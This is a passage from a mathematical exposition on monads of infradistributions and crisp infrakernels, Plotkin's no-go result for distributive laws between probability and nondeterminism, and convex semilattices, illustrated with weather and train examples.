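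The Kleisli category of a monad T has the same objects as the original category, but an arrow from X to Y is a map from X to TY. To compose K from X to TY with L from Y to TZ, we apply K, replace each outcome y by the belief L(y), and flatten. Suppose a train is late with probability 0.1 in dry weather and 0.4 in wet weather, and a passenger misses a connecting bus half the time when the train is late and never when it is on time. Under the composite kernel from weather to bus outcome, the passenger misses the bus with probability 0.05 in dry weather and 0.2 in wet weather. The three monad laws ensure that this composition is associative and that the unit acts as the identity.

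### The unit and flattening rule for infradistributions

The belief that is certain of x gives each payoff its value at x:

η(x)(f) = f(x).

Now let Φ be an infradistribution over □X, so that it is a belief about which belief in □X is right. Given a payoff f on X, each h in □X assigns it a value h(f). The map h ↦ h(f) is therefore a payoff on □X, and Φ can evaluate it:

flat(Φ)(f) = Φ( h ↦ h(f) ).

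Suppose weather office A puts the chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.5, and office B puts it between 0.1 and 0.3. An agent thinks A is the reliable office with probability between 0.4 and 0.7, and otherwise B is. The outdoor market, which earns 10 in dry weather and 4 in wet, is worth 7 under A's belief and 8.2 under B's. The adversary gives A as much weight as it can, so the market is worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8.2 = 7.36. The umbrella stall, which earns 2 in dry weather and 8 in wet, is worth 3.2 under A's belief and 2.6 under B's. Here the adversary gives A as little weight as it can, so the stall is worth 0.4 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 2.6 = 2.84. These two values give the flattened belief, a chance of rain between 0.14 and 0.44.

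The flattening rule is the infraprior formula with beliefs as the hypotheses. It is also the pushforward of Φ through the identity map on □X, which takes a belief h and returns it as the belief about the outcome.

### Checking the laws

Assume for now that every expression below has a value. For the first law, we apply the flattening rule and then the unit:

flat(η(h))(f) = η(h)( h′ ↦ h′(f) ) = h(f).

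For the second law, the pushforward η∗(h) replaces each outcome x in h by certainty about x. Flattening it gives

flat(η∗(h))(f) = η∗(h)( h′ ↦ h′(f) ) = h( x ↦ η(x)(f) ) = h( x ↦ f(x) ) = h(f).

The second equality is the definition of the pushforward and the third is the definition of the unit.

For associativity, let Ψ be a belief about beliefs about beliefs. If we flatten the outer two levels first, we get

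flat(flat(Ψ))(f) = flat(Ψ)( h ↦ h(f) ) = Ψ( Φ ↦ Φ( h ↦ h(f) ) ).

To flatten the inner two levels first, we push Ψ forward along the flattening map and then flatten the result:

flat(flat∗(Ψ))(f) = flat∗(Ψ)( h ↦ h(f) ) = Ψ( Φ ↦ flat(Φ)(f) ) = Ψ( Φ ↦ Φ( h ↦ h(f) ) ).

Both routes give the same expression. Flattening also commutes with relabelling. If g maps X to Y, then g∗(flat(Φ)) assigns a payoff f on Y the value Φ( h ↦ h(f∘g) ), and relabelling inside Φ before flattening gives the same value.

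### Why the laws come almost free

None of these lines uses concavity, monotonicity or normalisation. They hold for any maps from payoff functions to numbers, and all such maps together form the continuation monad. A continuation is the rest of a program, which turns an intermediate result into a final answer. An element of the continuation monad takes a continuation as input and returns the final answer. For beliefs, the continuation is the payoff function f and the final answer is its expected value.

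Sets and probability distributions can also be represented in the continuation monad. A finite set A becomes the map that sends f to its minimum over A, and a distribution becomes the map that sends f to its average. The flattening rules in the table then become the single rule Φ( h ↦ h(f) ).

Any family of such maps inherits the monad laws if it contains the certain beliefs and is closed under flattening. The second condition fails for medians. Divide nine voters into three districts of three, and let f be 1 for voters who support a candidate and 0 for the rest. The median of the three district medians is 1 exactly when the candidate wins most districts, so four supporters are enough if two are in each of two districts. If this rule were the median under some weighting of the nine voters, every such group of four would need at least half of the total weight. But these groups have on average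 only 4/9 of it, so no such weighting exists, and the family of medians is not closed under flattening.

Flattening preserves the conditions on infradistributions that don't involve topology. It preserves normalisation because Φ and every h send the constants 0 and 1 to themselves, and monotonicity because Φ and every h are monotone. It preserves concavity because each h assigns a mixture of two payoffs at least the same mixture of their values, and Φ is monotone and concave. The remaining question is whether h ↦ h(f) is always a bounded continuous payoff on □X, since Φ is otherwise undefined on it.

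### The category of infrakernels

Infrakernels can be composed without any flattening of beliefs about beliefs. If K is an infrakernel from X to Y and L is an infrakernel from Y to Z, their composite is

(L∘K)(x)(f) = K(x)( y ↦ L(y)(f) ).

This is the pushforward of K(x) through L. The composite is again an infrakernel. Its Lipschitz bound is at most the product of the bounds for K and L, and the arguments for pointwise convergence and shared almost-supports are the same as for the pushforward. The identity arrow is the unit η, which is an infrakernel because payoffs are continuous and a compact set of inputs is its own shared support. Composing a third infrakernel N gives

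K(x)( y ↦ L(y)( z ↦ N(z)(f) ) )

with either grouping, so composition is associative.

Suppose the chance of missing the bus is between 0 and 0.1 after a punctual train and between 0.5 and 0.9 after a late one. Composing this kernel with the lateness kernel gives the following ranges:

| Weather | Chance of a late train | Chance of missing the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
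| Wet | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.20 to 0.74 |

If we believe the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5, pushing this belief through the composite kernel gives a chance of missing the bus between 0.08 and 0.54. Pushing it through the lateness kernel first gives a chance of lateness between 0.16 and 0.55, and pushing that result through the bus kernel gives the same range, 0.08 to 0.54.

Kosoy and Appel point out that Polish spaces and infrakernels form a category, in which a belief over X is an arrow from a one-point space to X. This is because a kernel with one input consists of a single infradistribution and automatically satisfies the three conditions on infrakernels. Pushing h through K is the same as composing the arrows h and K.

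### The Lipschitz obstruction

General infradistributions don't form a monad on Polish spaces and continuous maps, although this looks like the Kleisli category of one. For any monad T, the identity map on TX is a Kleisli arrow from TX to X, and flattening is the pushforward through this arrow. The identity map on □X would therefore have to be an infrakernel from □X to X. That requires a single Lipschitz bound for all infradistributions over X, and no such bound exists. This obstruction and the check below that crisp beliefs avoid it follow from Kosoy and Appel's definitions but don't come from their posts.

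Pick a point x of X and, for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let

hₙ(f) = min( n f(x), 1 ).

Each hₙ is an infradistribution in which the adversary either multiplies the agent's payoff at x by n or replaces it with a guaranteed 1. Its Lipschitz constant is n, and it assigns the constant payoff −1 the value −n, so the payoff h ↦ h(−1) on □X has no lower bound.

Loosening the definition of infrakernels would not remove the difficulty. An agent could give each hₙ a probability proportional to 1/n². This is an ordinary probability distribution over □X, and so a legitimate belief about beliefs. But flattening it would give a loss of 1 the value minus infinity, as in the earlier mixture with these weights. Changing the topology on □X would not help either, because the bound has to cover every belief in □X, regardless of which ones count as close.

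We could try to avoid the problem by admitting only beliefs with Lipschitz constant at most some number L. Normalisation requires L to be at least 1, because h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. If L is greater than 1, flattening can produce a belief that exceeds the bound. When both levels of a belief about beliefs send a constant c to min(Lc, 1), the flattened belief sends it to min(L²c, 1), which has Lipschitz constant L². Flattening therefore preserves only the bound 1, which Appel adopted in the revised definition.

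### Crisp infradistributions form a monad

Crisp beliefs all have scale 1, so the identity map on the space of crisp beliefs over X meets the first condition on an infrakernel. It meets the second condition because beliefs that converge in Kosoy and Appel's distance also converge on every payoff. The third condition requires a shared almost-support for every compact collection of crisp beliefs. Each belief in such a collection is a compact set of probability distributions, and the union of these sets is also compact. By Prokhorov's theorem, for every ε > 0 some compact subset of X contains at least 1 − ε of the weight of every distribution in the union, so this subset serves as the shared almost-support.

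Flattening a crisp belief about crisp beliefs therefore gives an infradistribution. The result is crisp because constants and positive factors pass through both levels:

flat(Φ)(c + af) = Φ( h ↦ c + a h(f) ) = c + a flat(Φ)(f) for a ≥ 0.

For a monad on Polish spaces and continuous maps, the unit and flattening must also be continuous. The unit is continuous because certainty about x and certainty about x′ are no further apart than x and x′. Flattening is also continuous, because it never moves two beliefs further apart. The distance between two crisp beliefs is the largest difference between their values on payoffs with size and slope at most 1. If f is such a payoff, then |h(f)| is at most 1, and h(f) and h′(f) differ by at most the distance between h and h′. So h ↦ h(f) is also a payoff with size and slope at most 1, and flattened beliefs differ on f by at most the distance between the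 original beliefs.

The pushforward along a map g from X to Y is continuous for the same reason if g doesn't increase distances. Any other continuous g becomes such a map if we add the distance between g(x) and g(x′) to the distance between x and x′. This new metric is still complete and has the same convergent sequences. Kosoy and Appel proved that the choice of complete metric doesn't affect which sequences of infradistributions converge, so the pushforward is continuous for every continuous g.

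Crisp infradistributions thus form a monad on Polish spaces. Its Kleisli arrows are exactly the crisp infrakernels, because crisp beliefs have no guaranteed payoffs and so b-uniformity, the extra condition in Proposition 48, holds automatically. The transition kernels of infra-MDPs are Kleisli arrows of this monad.

The same checks work for 1-Lipschitz infradistributions, except that the Kleisli arrows don't match the infrakernels. The earlier train kernel that isn't b-uniform is a 1-Lipschitz infrakernel but not a Kleisli arrow, because it isn't continuous in the original distance. Appel's later corrections remove this mismatch.

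### Beliefs over a single point

The one-point space also gives C-additivity a categorical meaning. Every payoff on this space is a constant, so there is exactly one C-additive belief over it. Category theorists call a monad with this property affine. The monads of nonempty subsets and of probability distributions are both affine, since a single point has only one nonempty subset and one probability distribution.

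In the Kleisli category of an affine monad, there is exactly one arrow from any space X to the one-point space, and it discards X. Performing an uncertain step K from X to Y and then discarding the result is also an arrow from X to the point, so it equals discarding X directly. A step therefore has no effect if its result is never used, which is why projecting h⋉K to the first coordinate returns h when every K(x) is C-additive.

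The monad of general infradistributions isn't affine, because the one-point space has more than one belief over it. Each map c ↦ min(nc, 1) is a different one, and so is every other concave, increasing and Lipschitz function that fixes 0 and 1. This is why the earlier step that sends c to min(2c, 1) still changes the value of a payoff after the agent discards the step's output.

The monad of 1-Lipschitz infradistributions is nearly affine, because two 1-Lipschitz infradistributions over a one-point space can differ only on constants above 1, as c ↦ c and c ↦ min(c, 1) do.

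*Commutativity and liftings of codensity monads of probability measures* (2024) treats affineness as one condition for a Kleisli category to be a Markov category, a setting for doing probability theory using only copying, discarding and composition. Commutativity is another condition, and it is harder to satisfy under Knightian uncertainty.

The one-point space can have several beliefs for another reason too. Lynch (2023), in *Is the Kleisli category of the infradistributions monad a copy-discard category?*, calls the Kleisli category InfraStoch, after the category Stoch of Markov kernels. In that version, infradistributions are sets of probability distributions, including the empty set. The one-point space therefore has two beliefs, and a step can change the agent's beliefs even if its output is discarded. Suppose an agent knows nothing about whether the weather is dry or wet, and a step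 outputs the empty set when the weather is wet. If the adversary chooses wet weather, it has no options left, which counts as an infinite payoff for the agent, so the adversary has to choose dry weather. After discarding the step's output, the agent is certain that the weather is dry. The empty set works like an observation that rules out some inputs. Without it, the monad in Lynch's version would be affine.

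Appel's revised theory also admits the empty set, as a functional that gives every payoff an infinite value. In another version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a process may stop with a guaranteed payoff b. Appel works out that the beliefs over the empty space then form the interval [0,1]. No outcome is possible, so the process must have stopped already, and a belief specifies only the value of b. The empty space has no crisp beliefs because it has no probability distributions.

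### Other categories of infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel said, when describing the category of infrakernels, that they were still working on this side of the theory and that other categories of infradistributions behave differently. Changing which maps count as arrows can give a different category. Appel later showed that the kernels with jumps are the continuous maps into the same spaces of beliefs under a coarser topology, the Scott topology, provided they have suitable shared almost-supports. The Scott topology is sensitive to a payoff's value dropping below a given level but not to its rising. The spaces of beliefs aren't Polish under this topology, so these kernels can't be the Kleisli arrows of a monad on Polish spaces.

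The Scott topology comes from domain theory, which models the data types of programming languages as ordered sets. An element is higher in the order if it contains more information. For example, if a program has computed only the first six digits of an infinite binary string, its output lies below every complete string that begins with those six digits. Beliefs have a similar order, in which a smaller set of distributions is higher because it rules out more possibilities.

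Appel showed that the space of infradistribution-like functionals over a well-behaved domain is also a well-behaved domain. These functionals must be 1-Lipschitz, but they need only satisfy h(0) ≥ 0 rather than full normalisation. The proof requires taking the infimum of infinitely many functionals. This infimum may be discontinuous if their Lipschitz constants are unbounded, but if the constants share a bound, the infimum satisfies it too. Appel chose 1 as the bound because many operations preserve it.

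Daniel Filan conjectured that this construction is a monad, and Appel confirmed it. The unit represents certainty, and the infrakernel pushforward is the rule for composing steps. A programmer could in principle use the monad to describe uncertainty about any data type in a language such as Haskell, including recursive types. The corresponding construction for ordinary probability distributions is harder to use in this way because it destroys much of the order structure of a domain and leads outside the categories that programmers commonly use to define such types.

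Appel also studied the spaces that come with a rule for reducing any belief over X to a single point of X. Category theorists call them the algebras of a monad. An algebra of the probability monad has a rule for averaging its points. For infradistributions, Appel used the version with payoffs between 0 and 1, and with λ + b at most 1 for every a-measure that generates the belief. A compact metrisable space is an algebra of this monad exactly when

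- it has a continuous rule for averaging points,
- it has a continuous rule for taking the greatest lower bound of a compact set of points, and the resulting order has a top element,
- averaging several sets and then taking the lower bound gives the same point as taking the lower bound of each set and then averaging.

The interval [0,1] is an example. Suppose the sets {0.2, 0.6} and {0.4, 1} have equal weights. Averaging each number in the first set with each number in the second gives {0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8}. The minimum of this set is 0.3, which is also the average of the original minima, 0.2 and 0.4. The rule for reducing a belief about numbers in [0,1] to a single number is then to take the belief's worst-case expectation.

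The algebras form a category whose arrows preserve averages, lower bounds, and the top and bottom elements. Appel found that the coproduct of □X and □Y in this category is □(X+Y). Appel expected □(X×Y) to be the counterpart of a product for independent systems, but couldn't extend the construction from spaces of beliefs to all algebras.

Kosoy has also proposed a logic whose statements describe infra-Bayesian beliefs, and interpreting those statements requires a category. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* examines several candidates, partly because some of the maps the logic requires aren't continuous, and finds none that works.

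## Why probability and nondeterminism have no distributive law

Crisp infradistributions are sets of probability distributions, and sets and probability distributions each form a monad. Computer scientists call uncertainty without probabilities nondeterminism. They use the monad of sets for programs whose environment makes unspecified choices, and the monad of distributions for programs that toss coins. For programs with both features, it would be convenient to combine the two monads into one without having to check the monad laws again. The standard tool for this is a distributive law, which Jon Beck introduced in 1969, but no distributive law exists for sets and probability distributions.

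Let DX be the set of probability distributions over X with finitely many possible outcomes, and let PX be the set of nonempty finite subsets of X. An element of PDX is a finite set of distributions, from which the adversary picks one and chance then picks the outcome. To make PD a monad, we need a rule for flattening PDPDX into PDX. In PDPDX the adversary and chance each move twice, taking turns. If we could swap the middle two moves, the adversary would make both of its moves first. We could then merge the adversary's moves by taking unions and the chance moves by taking weighted averages.

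### The four conditions

For monads S and T, a distributive law is a family of maps λ from STX to TSX, one for each X. The maps must be natural, meaning that relabelling the outcomes before applying λ gives the same result as relabelling them afterwards. They must also satisfy four conditions, in which η and μ are the unit and flattening rule of the monad in the superscript. Sλ means applying λ inside the layer S, and λS means applying λ with SX in place of X.

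| Condition | In symbols | Meaning for S = D and T = P |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of S | λ ∘ η^S T = T η^S | Certainty about a set becomes the set of certainties about its members |
| Unit of T | λ ∘ S η^T = η^T S | A distribution over one-element sets becomes a set with one member, the same distribution over the elements |
| Flattening of S | λ ∘ μ^S T = T μ^S ∘ λS ∘ Sλ | Averaging two chance moves and then swapping gives the same result as swapping past each in turn and then averaging |
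| Flattening of T | λ ∘ S μ^T = μ^T S ∘ Tλ ∘ λT | Merging two adversary moves and then swapping gives the same result as swapping past each in turn and then merging |

Beck proved that any such λ makes TS a monad. To make PD a monad, we therefore need a law from DP to PD, which turns a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. Papers disagree on how to name this direction. *Distributing probability over nondeterminism* (Varacca and Winskel, 2006) describes it as distributing probability over nondeterminism, whereas *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2024) calls it a law of nondeterminism over probability.

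The name "distributive law" comes from school algebra, and Zwart and Marsden (2022), in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws*, give the original example. Let S be the monad of lists, with each list written as a product, and let T be the monad of formal sums with integer coefficients. Expanding brackets turns a product of sums into a sum of products:

(a + 2b)(c − d) = ac − ad + 2bc − 2bd.

A product with one factor is already expanded, and a product of single letters is already a sum with one term, so the two unit conditions hold. The flattening conditions hold because we can expand a long product in stages and remove brackets inside a factor before or after expanding. The composite monad consists of polynomials in which the order of the variables matters. Its flattening rule substitutes polynomials into a polynomial and multiplies out.

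### Expanding brackets with chance and an adversary

The obvious way to do the same for probability is to let the adversary plan ahead. Suppose a fair coin selects one of the sets {a, b} and {c, d}, and the adversary then picks an element of that set. The adversary has four plans, which give the set

{ ½a + ½c, ½a + ½d, ½b + ½c, ½b + ½d }.

In general, this rule picks one element from each set and mixes the picks with the original weights, as the selection functions of the semidirect product do.

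The rule satisfies both unit conditions but is not natural. If we relabel c as a and d as b, both sets become {a, b}, so we get {a, b} with certainty. The rule turns this into {δa, δb}, where δa means certainty about a. But if we apply the rule first and relabel afterwards, we get {δa, ½a + ½b, δb}. The extra mixture comes from plans that pair a with d or b with c. Relabelling first rules out such plans because it merges the two sets, so the choice can no longer depend on the coin.

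Varacca and Winskel show how this affects a program with three commands:

1. Toss a fair coin to set x to 0 or 1.
2. Set x to 0.
3. Let the adversary set x to 0 or 1.

Suppose we compose commands by the planning rule. If we combine the last two commands first, they give the adversary a choice between 0 and 1 for each starting value of x. Adding the coin toss then lets the adversary choose separately for heads and tails, so the possible results are δ0, ½δ0 + ½δ1 and δ1. If we combine the first two commands first, x is 0 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The adversary then makes a single choice, so the possible results are only δ0 and δ1. The composition is therefore not associative, so it cannot come from a monad.

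The planning rule expresses the equation

A +ₚ (B ∪ C) = (A +ₚ B) ∪ (A +ₚ C),

where A +ₚ B means A with probability p and B otherwise. Tossing a coin between two copies of the same thing makes no difference, so we also want A +ₚ A = A. Together, these equations give

A ∪ B = (A ∪ B) +ₚ (A ∪ B) = A ∪ B ∪ (A +ₚ B) ∪ (B +ₚ A).

A choice between two options would therefore have to include mixtures of them, but the set {δa, δb} contains none. Varacca and Winskel relate this to a theorem Gautam proved in 1957. If we extend operations to sets by applying them to the members, an equation carries over exactly when each variable occurs at most once on each side. The equation A +ₚ A = A does not carry over, because A occurs twice on the left.

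Gautam's theorem leaves open whether a less obvious rule might work. Gordon Plotkin found an argument that excludes all of them.

### Plotkin's counterexample

Suppose that λ is a distributive law from DP to PD. Let X = {a, b, c, d}, let Ξ = ½{a, b} + ½{c, d}, and let R = λ(Ξ). We know only that R is a set of distributions over X. We apply three relabellings to Ξ, chosen so that a unit condition determines the value of λ on each relabelled version of Ξ.

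| Relabelling | Ξ becomes | λ turns this into | Condition used |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: c to a, d to b | certainty about {a, b} | {δa, δb} | unit of D |
| f₂: c to b, d to a | certainty about {a, b} | {δa, δb} | unit of D |
| f₃: b to a, d to c | ½{a} + ½{c} | {½a + ½c} | unit of P |

By naturality, applying each relabelling to every distribution in R must give the set in the third column.

The first two relabellings give an upper bound on R. Under f₁, a distribution becomes δa only if all its weight is on a and c, and it becomes δb only if all its weight is on b and d. Every distribution in R therefore has all its weight on {a, c} or all its weight on {b, d}. In the same way, f₂ shows that every distribution in R has all its weight on {a, d} or all its weight on {b, c}. Each of the first two pairs has exactly one element in common with each of the second two. So every distribution in R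 is certain of a single point:

R ⊆ { δa, δb, δc, δd }.

The third relabelling gives a lower bound. Some distribution in R must become ½a + ½c under f₃, so it must put weight ½ on each of {a, b} and {c, d}. None of the four distributions in the upper bound does this, so λ cannot exist.

The proof uses naturality three times, the unit condition for D twice and the unit condition for P once. It never uses the flattening conditions, so dropping them would not help. Allowing the empty set would not help either, because f₃ requires R to have a member. The proof also relies on three equations:

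- ½A + ½A = A makes the two sets merge into one under f₁ and f₂.
- {b, a} = {a, b} makes the sets equal under f₂, which reverses the second one.
- {a, a} = {a} turns the sets into single elements under f₃.

The set R would have to satisfy both unit conditions. The one for D stops the adversary from using a coin toss that doesn't affect its options, and the one for P preserves the coin's randomness when the adversary has no choice to make.

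Varacca and Winskel state the result for finite measures of any total weight, and Varacca (2002), in *The Powerdomain of Indexed Valuations*, gives the same proof for probability distributions. According to Goubault-Larrecq, the argument also rules out distributive laws between the corresponding monads on topological spaces.

A more recent theorem shows that the unit condition for D has to be dropped. In *The Only Distributive Law Over the Powerset Monad Is the One You Know*, Goncharov, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) allow sets to be infinite or empty, and require naturality and the two conditions on P but not the two on D. They prove that at most one rule meets these requirements for each of a large class of constructions, including discrete probability distributions. For distributions this rule exists, and it divides the weight of each set among its members in every possible way. It sends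 Ξ to the set of all distributions with weight ½ on {a, b} and ½ on {c, d}. But it sends certainty about {a, b} to the set of all distributions over a and b, whereas the unit condition for D allows only δa and δb. Weak distributive laws, which drop this condition, lead to convex sets of distributions.

### The general theorem

Zwart and Marsden asked which features of the two monads make Plotkin's argument work. They describe each monad by an algebraic theory, made up of operations and equations. The monad's elements are the terms built from variables with these operations, and two terms count as the same element if the equations make them equal. For sets the main operation is union, and for distributions the operations are the mixtures +ₚ with 0 < p < 1.

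Their simplest theorem concerns laws from ST to TS. No such law exists if the theory of T has a term t(x, y) and the theory of S has a term s(x, y) with the following properties:

- t is commutative: t(x, y) = t(y, x).
- t is idempotent: t(x, x) = x.
- Every term equal to t(x, y) contains no variables other than x and y.
- s is idempotent: s(x, x) = x.
- Every term equal to a single variable x contains no other variable.
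- Every term equal to s(x, y) contains at least two variables.

The fifth and sixth properties concern terms in the theory of S. The theorem gives Plotkin's result when t is union and s is the equal mixture.

The proof starts from s(t(1, 2), t(3, 4)), which is Ξ written as a term. A distributive law would make this equal to some term of T with terms of S inside it. Substituting variables according to f₁ and f₂ shows that each inner term contains at most one variable, but substituting according to f₃ shows that one of them contains at least two.

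Whether the conditions on variables hold depends on how we write the theory. If we also allow mixtures with p = 1, then x = x +₁ y, so a term equal to x contains y and the fifth property fails. Zwart and Marsden therefore require the conditions on variables to hold only for a selected set of terms. Every term must equal some term in the set, and renaming variables in a term from the set must give another term in the set. The terms that don't use mixtures with p = 0 or p = 1 form such a set.

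Union and the equal mixture are both commutative and idempotent, so each can play either role in the theorem. The theorem therefore also rules out a law from PD to DP, a law that swaps two layers of sets, and a law that swaps two layers of probability. The last result was new.

Idempotence alone is not enough for the theorem, because the reader monad has an idempotent operation and still distributes over itself. In this monad, the outcome depends on a state that the program can read. With two states, x ∗ y means "x in the first state and y in the second". Then x ∗ x = x, but x ∗ y and y ∗ x differ, and no other term has the properties required of t. Another theorem by Zwart and Marsden replaces commutativity with further conditions on variables, but its proof also needs the flattening conditions.

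Some distributive laws fail for reasons unrelated to idempotence. One of Zwart and Marsden's theorems, about theories with more than one constant, exposed an error in a published law for lists and exceptions. *Distributive Laws of Monadic Containers* (2025) adapts this theorem to a different class of monads. Zwart and Marsden also show that the list monad does not distribute over itself, which had been an open question.

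### Turning sets of distributions into distributions over sets

A law from PD to DP would put the chance move first and make DP a monad. Varacca states that an argument very similar to Plotkin's rules out such a law, but does not give it. We can get it by swapping the roles of sets and mixtures in Plotkin's argument. Let Θ = { ½a + ½b, ½c + ½d }, and suppose a law maps Θ to a distribution Q over sets.

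f₁ and f₂ each map both distributions in Θ to ½a + ½b, so Θ becomes {½a + ½b}. By the unit condition for P, the law sends this set to ½{a} + ½{b}. Every set with positive probability under Q must therefore lie inside {a, c} or {b, d} (from f₁) and inside {a, d} or {b, c} (from f₂), so it has only one element. Under f₃, Θ becomes {δa, δc}, which the law sends to certainty about {a, c} by the unit condition for D. But relabelling a one-element set cannot produce a two-element set, so the law does not exist.

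This time the argument uses A ∪ A = A twice and ½a + ½a = a once. Varacca therefore attributes the failure in this direction to the idempotence of union and the failure in Plotkin's direction to the idempotence of mixtures.

Multisets count how often each element occurs, and their union is not idempotent. They have a distributive law in this direction, and *Multisets and Distributions* (2023) gives a simplified proof of it. The law draws independently from each distribution and collects the results in a multiset. Two fair coins give two heads with probability ¼, one head and one tail with probability ½, and two tails with probability ¼. A set cannot contain the same coin twice, so there is only one draw, and a head and a tail never occur together.

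The multiset monad also distributes over itself, unlike the monad of sets. In *Don't Try This at Home*, Zwart and Marsden (2018) take two copies of the multiset that contains a once and b twice. Choosing one element from each copy in every possible way gives the pair aa once, ab four times and bb four times, which are the coefficients in (a + 2b)² = a² + 4ab + 4b².

### Monads that do not need the law

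Beck also showed which monad structures a distributive law can produce. A monad structure on PD comes from a law exactly when

- its unit sends x to the set whose only member is δx,
- finite sets and distributions both keep their own flattening rules inside PD,
- flattening leaves a set of distributions unchanged if we first replace each distribution d in it by certainty about the set {d}.

Plotkin's argument rules out every monad structure of this kind on PD, but not others. Dahlqvist and Neves (2018) proved in *Compositional semantics for new paradigms* that PD has no monad structure at all for the version of P that includes the empty set.

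Both results are about arbitrary sets of ordinary distributions, so they don't rule out a common monad for probability and nondeterminism if we change either the sets or the distributions. Varacca and Winskel replace distributions with indexed valuations, which are weighted lists of outcomes where order doesn't matter and an outcome can occur several times, so ½a + ½a is different from δa. The planning rule is then a distributive law. Plotkin's argument fails because f₁ now turns Ξ into ½{a, b} + ½{a, b}, which is no longer certainty about {a, b}.

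The program with three commands then has the same results however we group it. After the first two commands the state is ½0 + ½0, which still records the coin toss, so the adversary can choose separately for each half. The possible results are ½0 + ½0, ½0 + ½1 and ½1 + ½1. The drawback is that tossing a coin and ignoring the outcome is no longer the same as not tossing it.

The other option is to change which sets are allowed. The monad of crisp infradistributions allows only compact convex sets. Varacca and Winskel describe a similar monad of convex sets, each generated by finitely many measures, and note that it does not come from any distributive law of the kind Plotkin excluded. A convex set with more than one member is infinite, so these sets are generally not elements of PD, and composing them does not require a law from DP to PD.

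## Monads of convex sets of distributions

The planning rule failed because relabelling outcomes before applying it gave {δa, δb}, while relabelling afterwards gave {δa, ½δa + ½δb, δb}. If we add all mixtures, both become the set of all distributions over a and b. Adding mixtures works for any relabelling because, when relabelling makes two sets equal, a plan that picks different elements from them produces a mixture of the distributions produced by plans that pick the same element from both.

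The program with three commands also becomes consistent, since its possible results are now all the distributions over 0 and 1 however we group the commands.

Computer scientists include the mixtures for a separate reason. Mio and Vignudelli (2020), in *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability*, credit Segala with the observation that a scheduler, which settles a system's unspecified choices, can make those choices at random. The mixtures make no difference to an agent that looks only at the worst case, because a mixture's expected payoff is never below the lowest expected payoff among its components.

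### The monad and its axioms

Let C(X) contain every nonempty convex set that we can generate by mixing finitely many distributions over X, each with finitely many possible outcomes. Certainty about x is the set {δx}. For flattening, let 𝒮 be a convex set of distributions over C(X). Each member of 𝒮 gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to some sets S₁, …, Sₙ, and

flat(𝒮) = ⋃ { p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ : dᵢ in Sᵢ for every i },

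where the union runs over all members of 𝒮.

In the earlier example of the two weather offices, office A puts the chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.5, office B puts it between 0.1 and 0.3, and A is the reliable one with probability w between 0.4 and 0.7. For a fixed w, the weighted averages run from 0.1 + 0.1w to 0.3 + 0.2w, which is 0.14 to 0.38 at w = 0.4 and 0.17 to 0.44 at w = 0.7. The union over all w is 0.14 to 0.44, the same range we found from worst-case expectations.

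The monad laws also follow from this agreement. The lowest expectation of f over flat(𝒮) is Φ( h ↦ h(f) ), where Φ and h are the worst-case expectations for 𝒮 and for the sets inside it. We have already checked the laws for that formula, and they also hold for flat because different sets in C(X) have different worst-case expectations.

On a finite space, every set in C(X) is a crisp infradistribution, but some crisp infradistributions are not in C(X). For example, the distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and a disc inside it is compact and convex but is not the convex hull of finitely many distributions.

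We can also describe C(X) by equations. We write a ∨ b for the adversary's choice between a and b, and a +ₚ b for a with probability p and b otherwise, where 0 < p < 1. A convex semilattice is a set with these operations that satisfies the following axioms.

| Operation | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Choice | a ∨ a = a; a ∨ b = b ∨ a; (a ∨ b) ∨ c = a ∨ (b ∨ c) |
| Mixing | a +ₚ a = a; a +ₚ b = b +₁₋ₚ a; (a +_q b) +ₚ c = a +_{pq} (b +_r c) with r = p(1 − q)/(1 − pq) |
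| Both | a +ₚ (b ∨ c) = (a +ₚ b) ∨ (a +ₚ c) |

In C(X), a ∨ b is the convex hull of the union, and a +ₚ b is the set of all p-weighted averages of a member of a and a member of b. The axioms imply that a ∨ b includes a +ₚ b. This can fail for arbitrary sets, where ∨ is plain union, but it holds for convex sets with the convex hull.

These axioms are also complete, meaning that two expressions can be proved equal from them exactly when they describe the same convex set. Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2020), in *Presenting convex sets of probability distributions by convex semilattices and unique bases*, prove this by showing that each set in C(X) has only one base, meaning a finite list of distributions that generates it and in which none is a mixture of the others. If there were two bases, we could write any member d of one as a mixture of members of the other, and write each of those as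 a mixture of members of d's own base. This makes d a mixture of members of its own base, so all the weight must fall on d, since otherwise d would be a mixture of the others. Each member of the other base used in the mixture must then equal d, so d belongs to both bases. For the weather belief, the base consists of the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5, which are the two that the program of Aryal and colleagues stores.

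The axioms allow short proofs about programs. Affeldt, Garrigue and colleagues (2020), in *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism*, consider a program that tosses a biased coin, lets the adversary pick a bit, and reports whether the two match. If the coin lands heads, the adversary chooses between true and false, and if it lands tails, between false and true. The whole program is

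(true ∨ false) +ₚ (false ∨ true) = true ∨ false,

so the coin has no effect. This explains why the earlier bet on a match was worth 0 when the coin came first.

Reversing the last axiom has drastic consequences. Suppose that a ∨ (b +ₚ c) = (a ∨ b) +ₚ (a ∨ c), and let m = a ∨ b and x = a +ₚ m. Then a ∨ x = x and m ∨ x = m, so

x = x ∨ x = (a ∨ x) +ₚ (m ∨ x) = x +ₚ m.

On the left side *a* has probability *p*, and on the right side it has probability *p*², so the theory doesn't distinguish these probabilities. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof by Keimel and Plotkin that all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 become indistinguishable. Gibbons and Hinze published axioms for reasoning about programs that had the same consequence, although their own results didn't depend on it. To make sure that the corrected axioms don't have this consequence, Affeldt and colleagues built a monad of convex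 sets in the proof assistant Coq and checked that it satisfies them.

### Weak distributive laws

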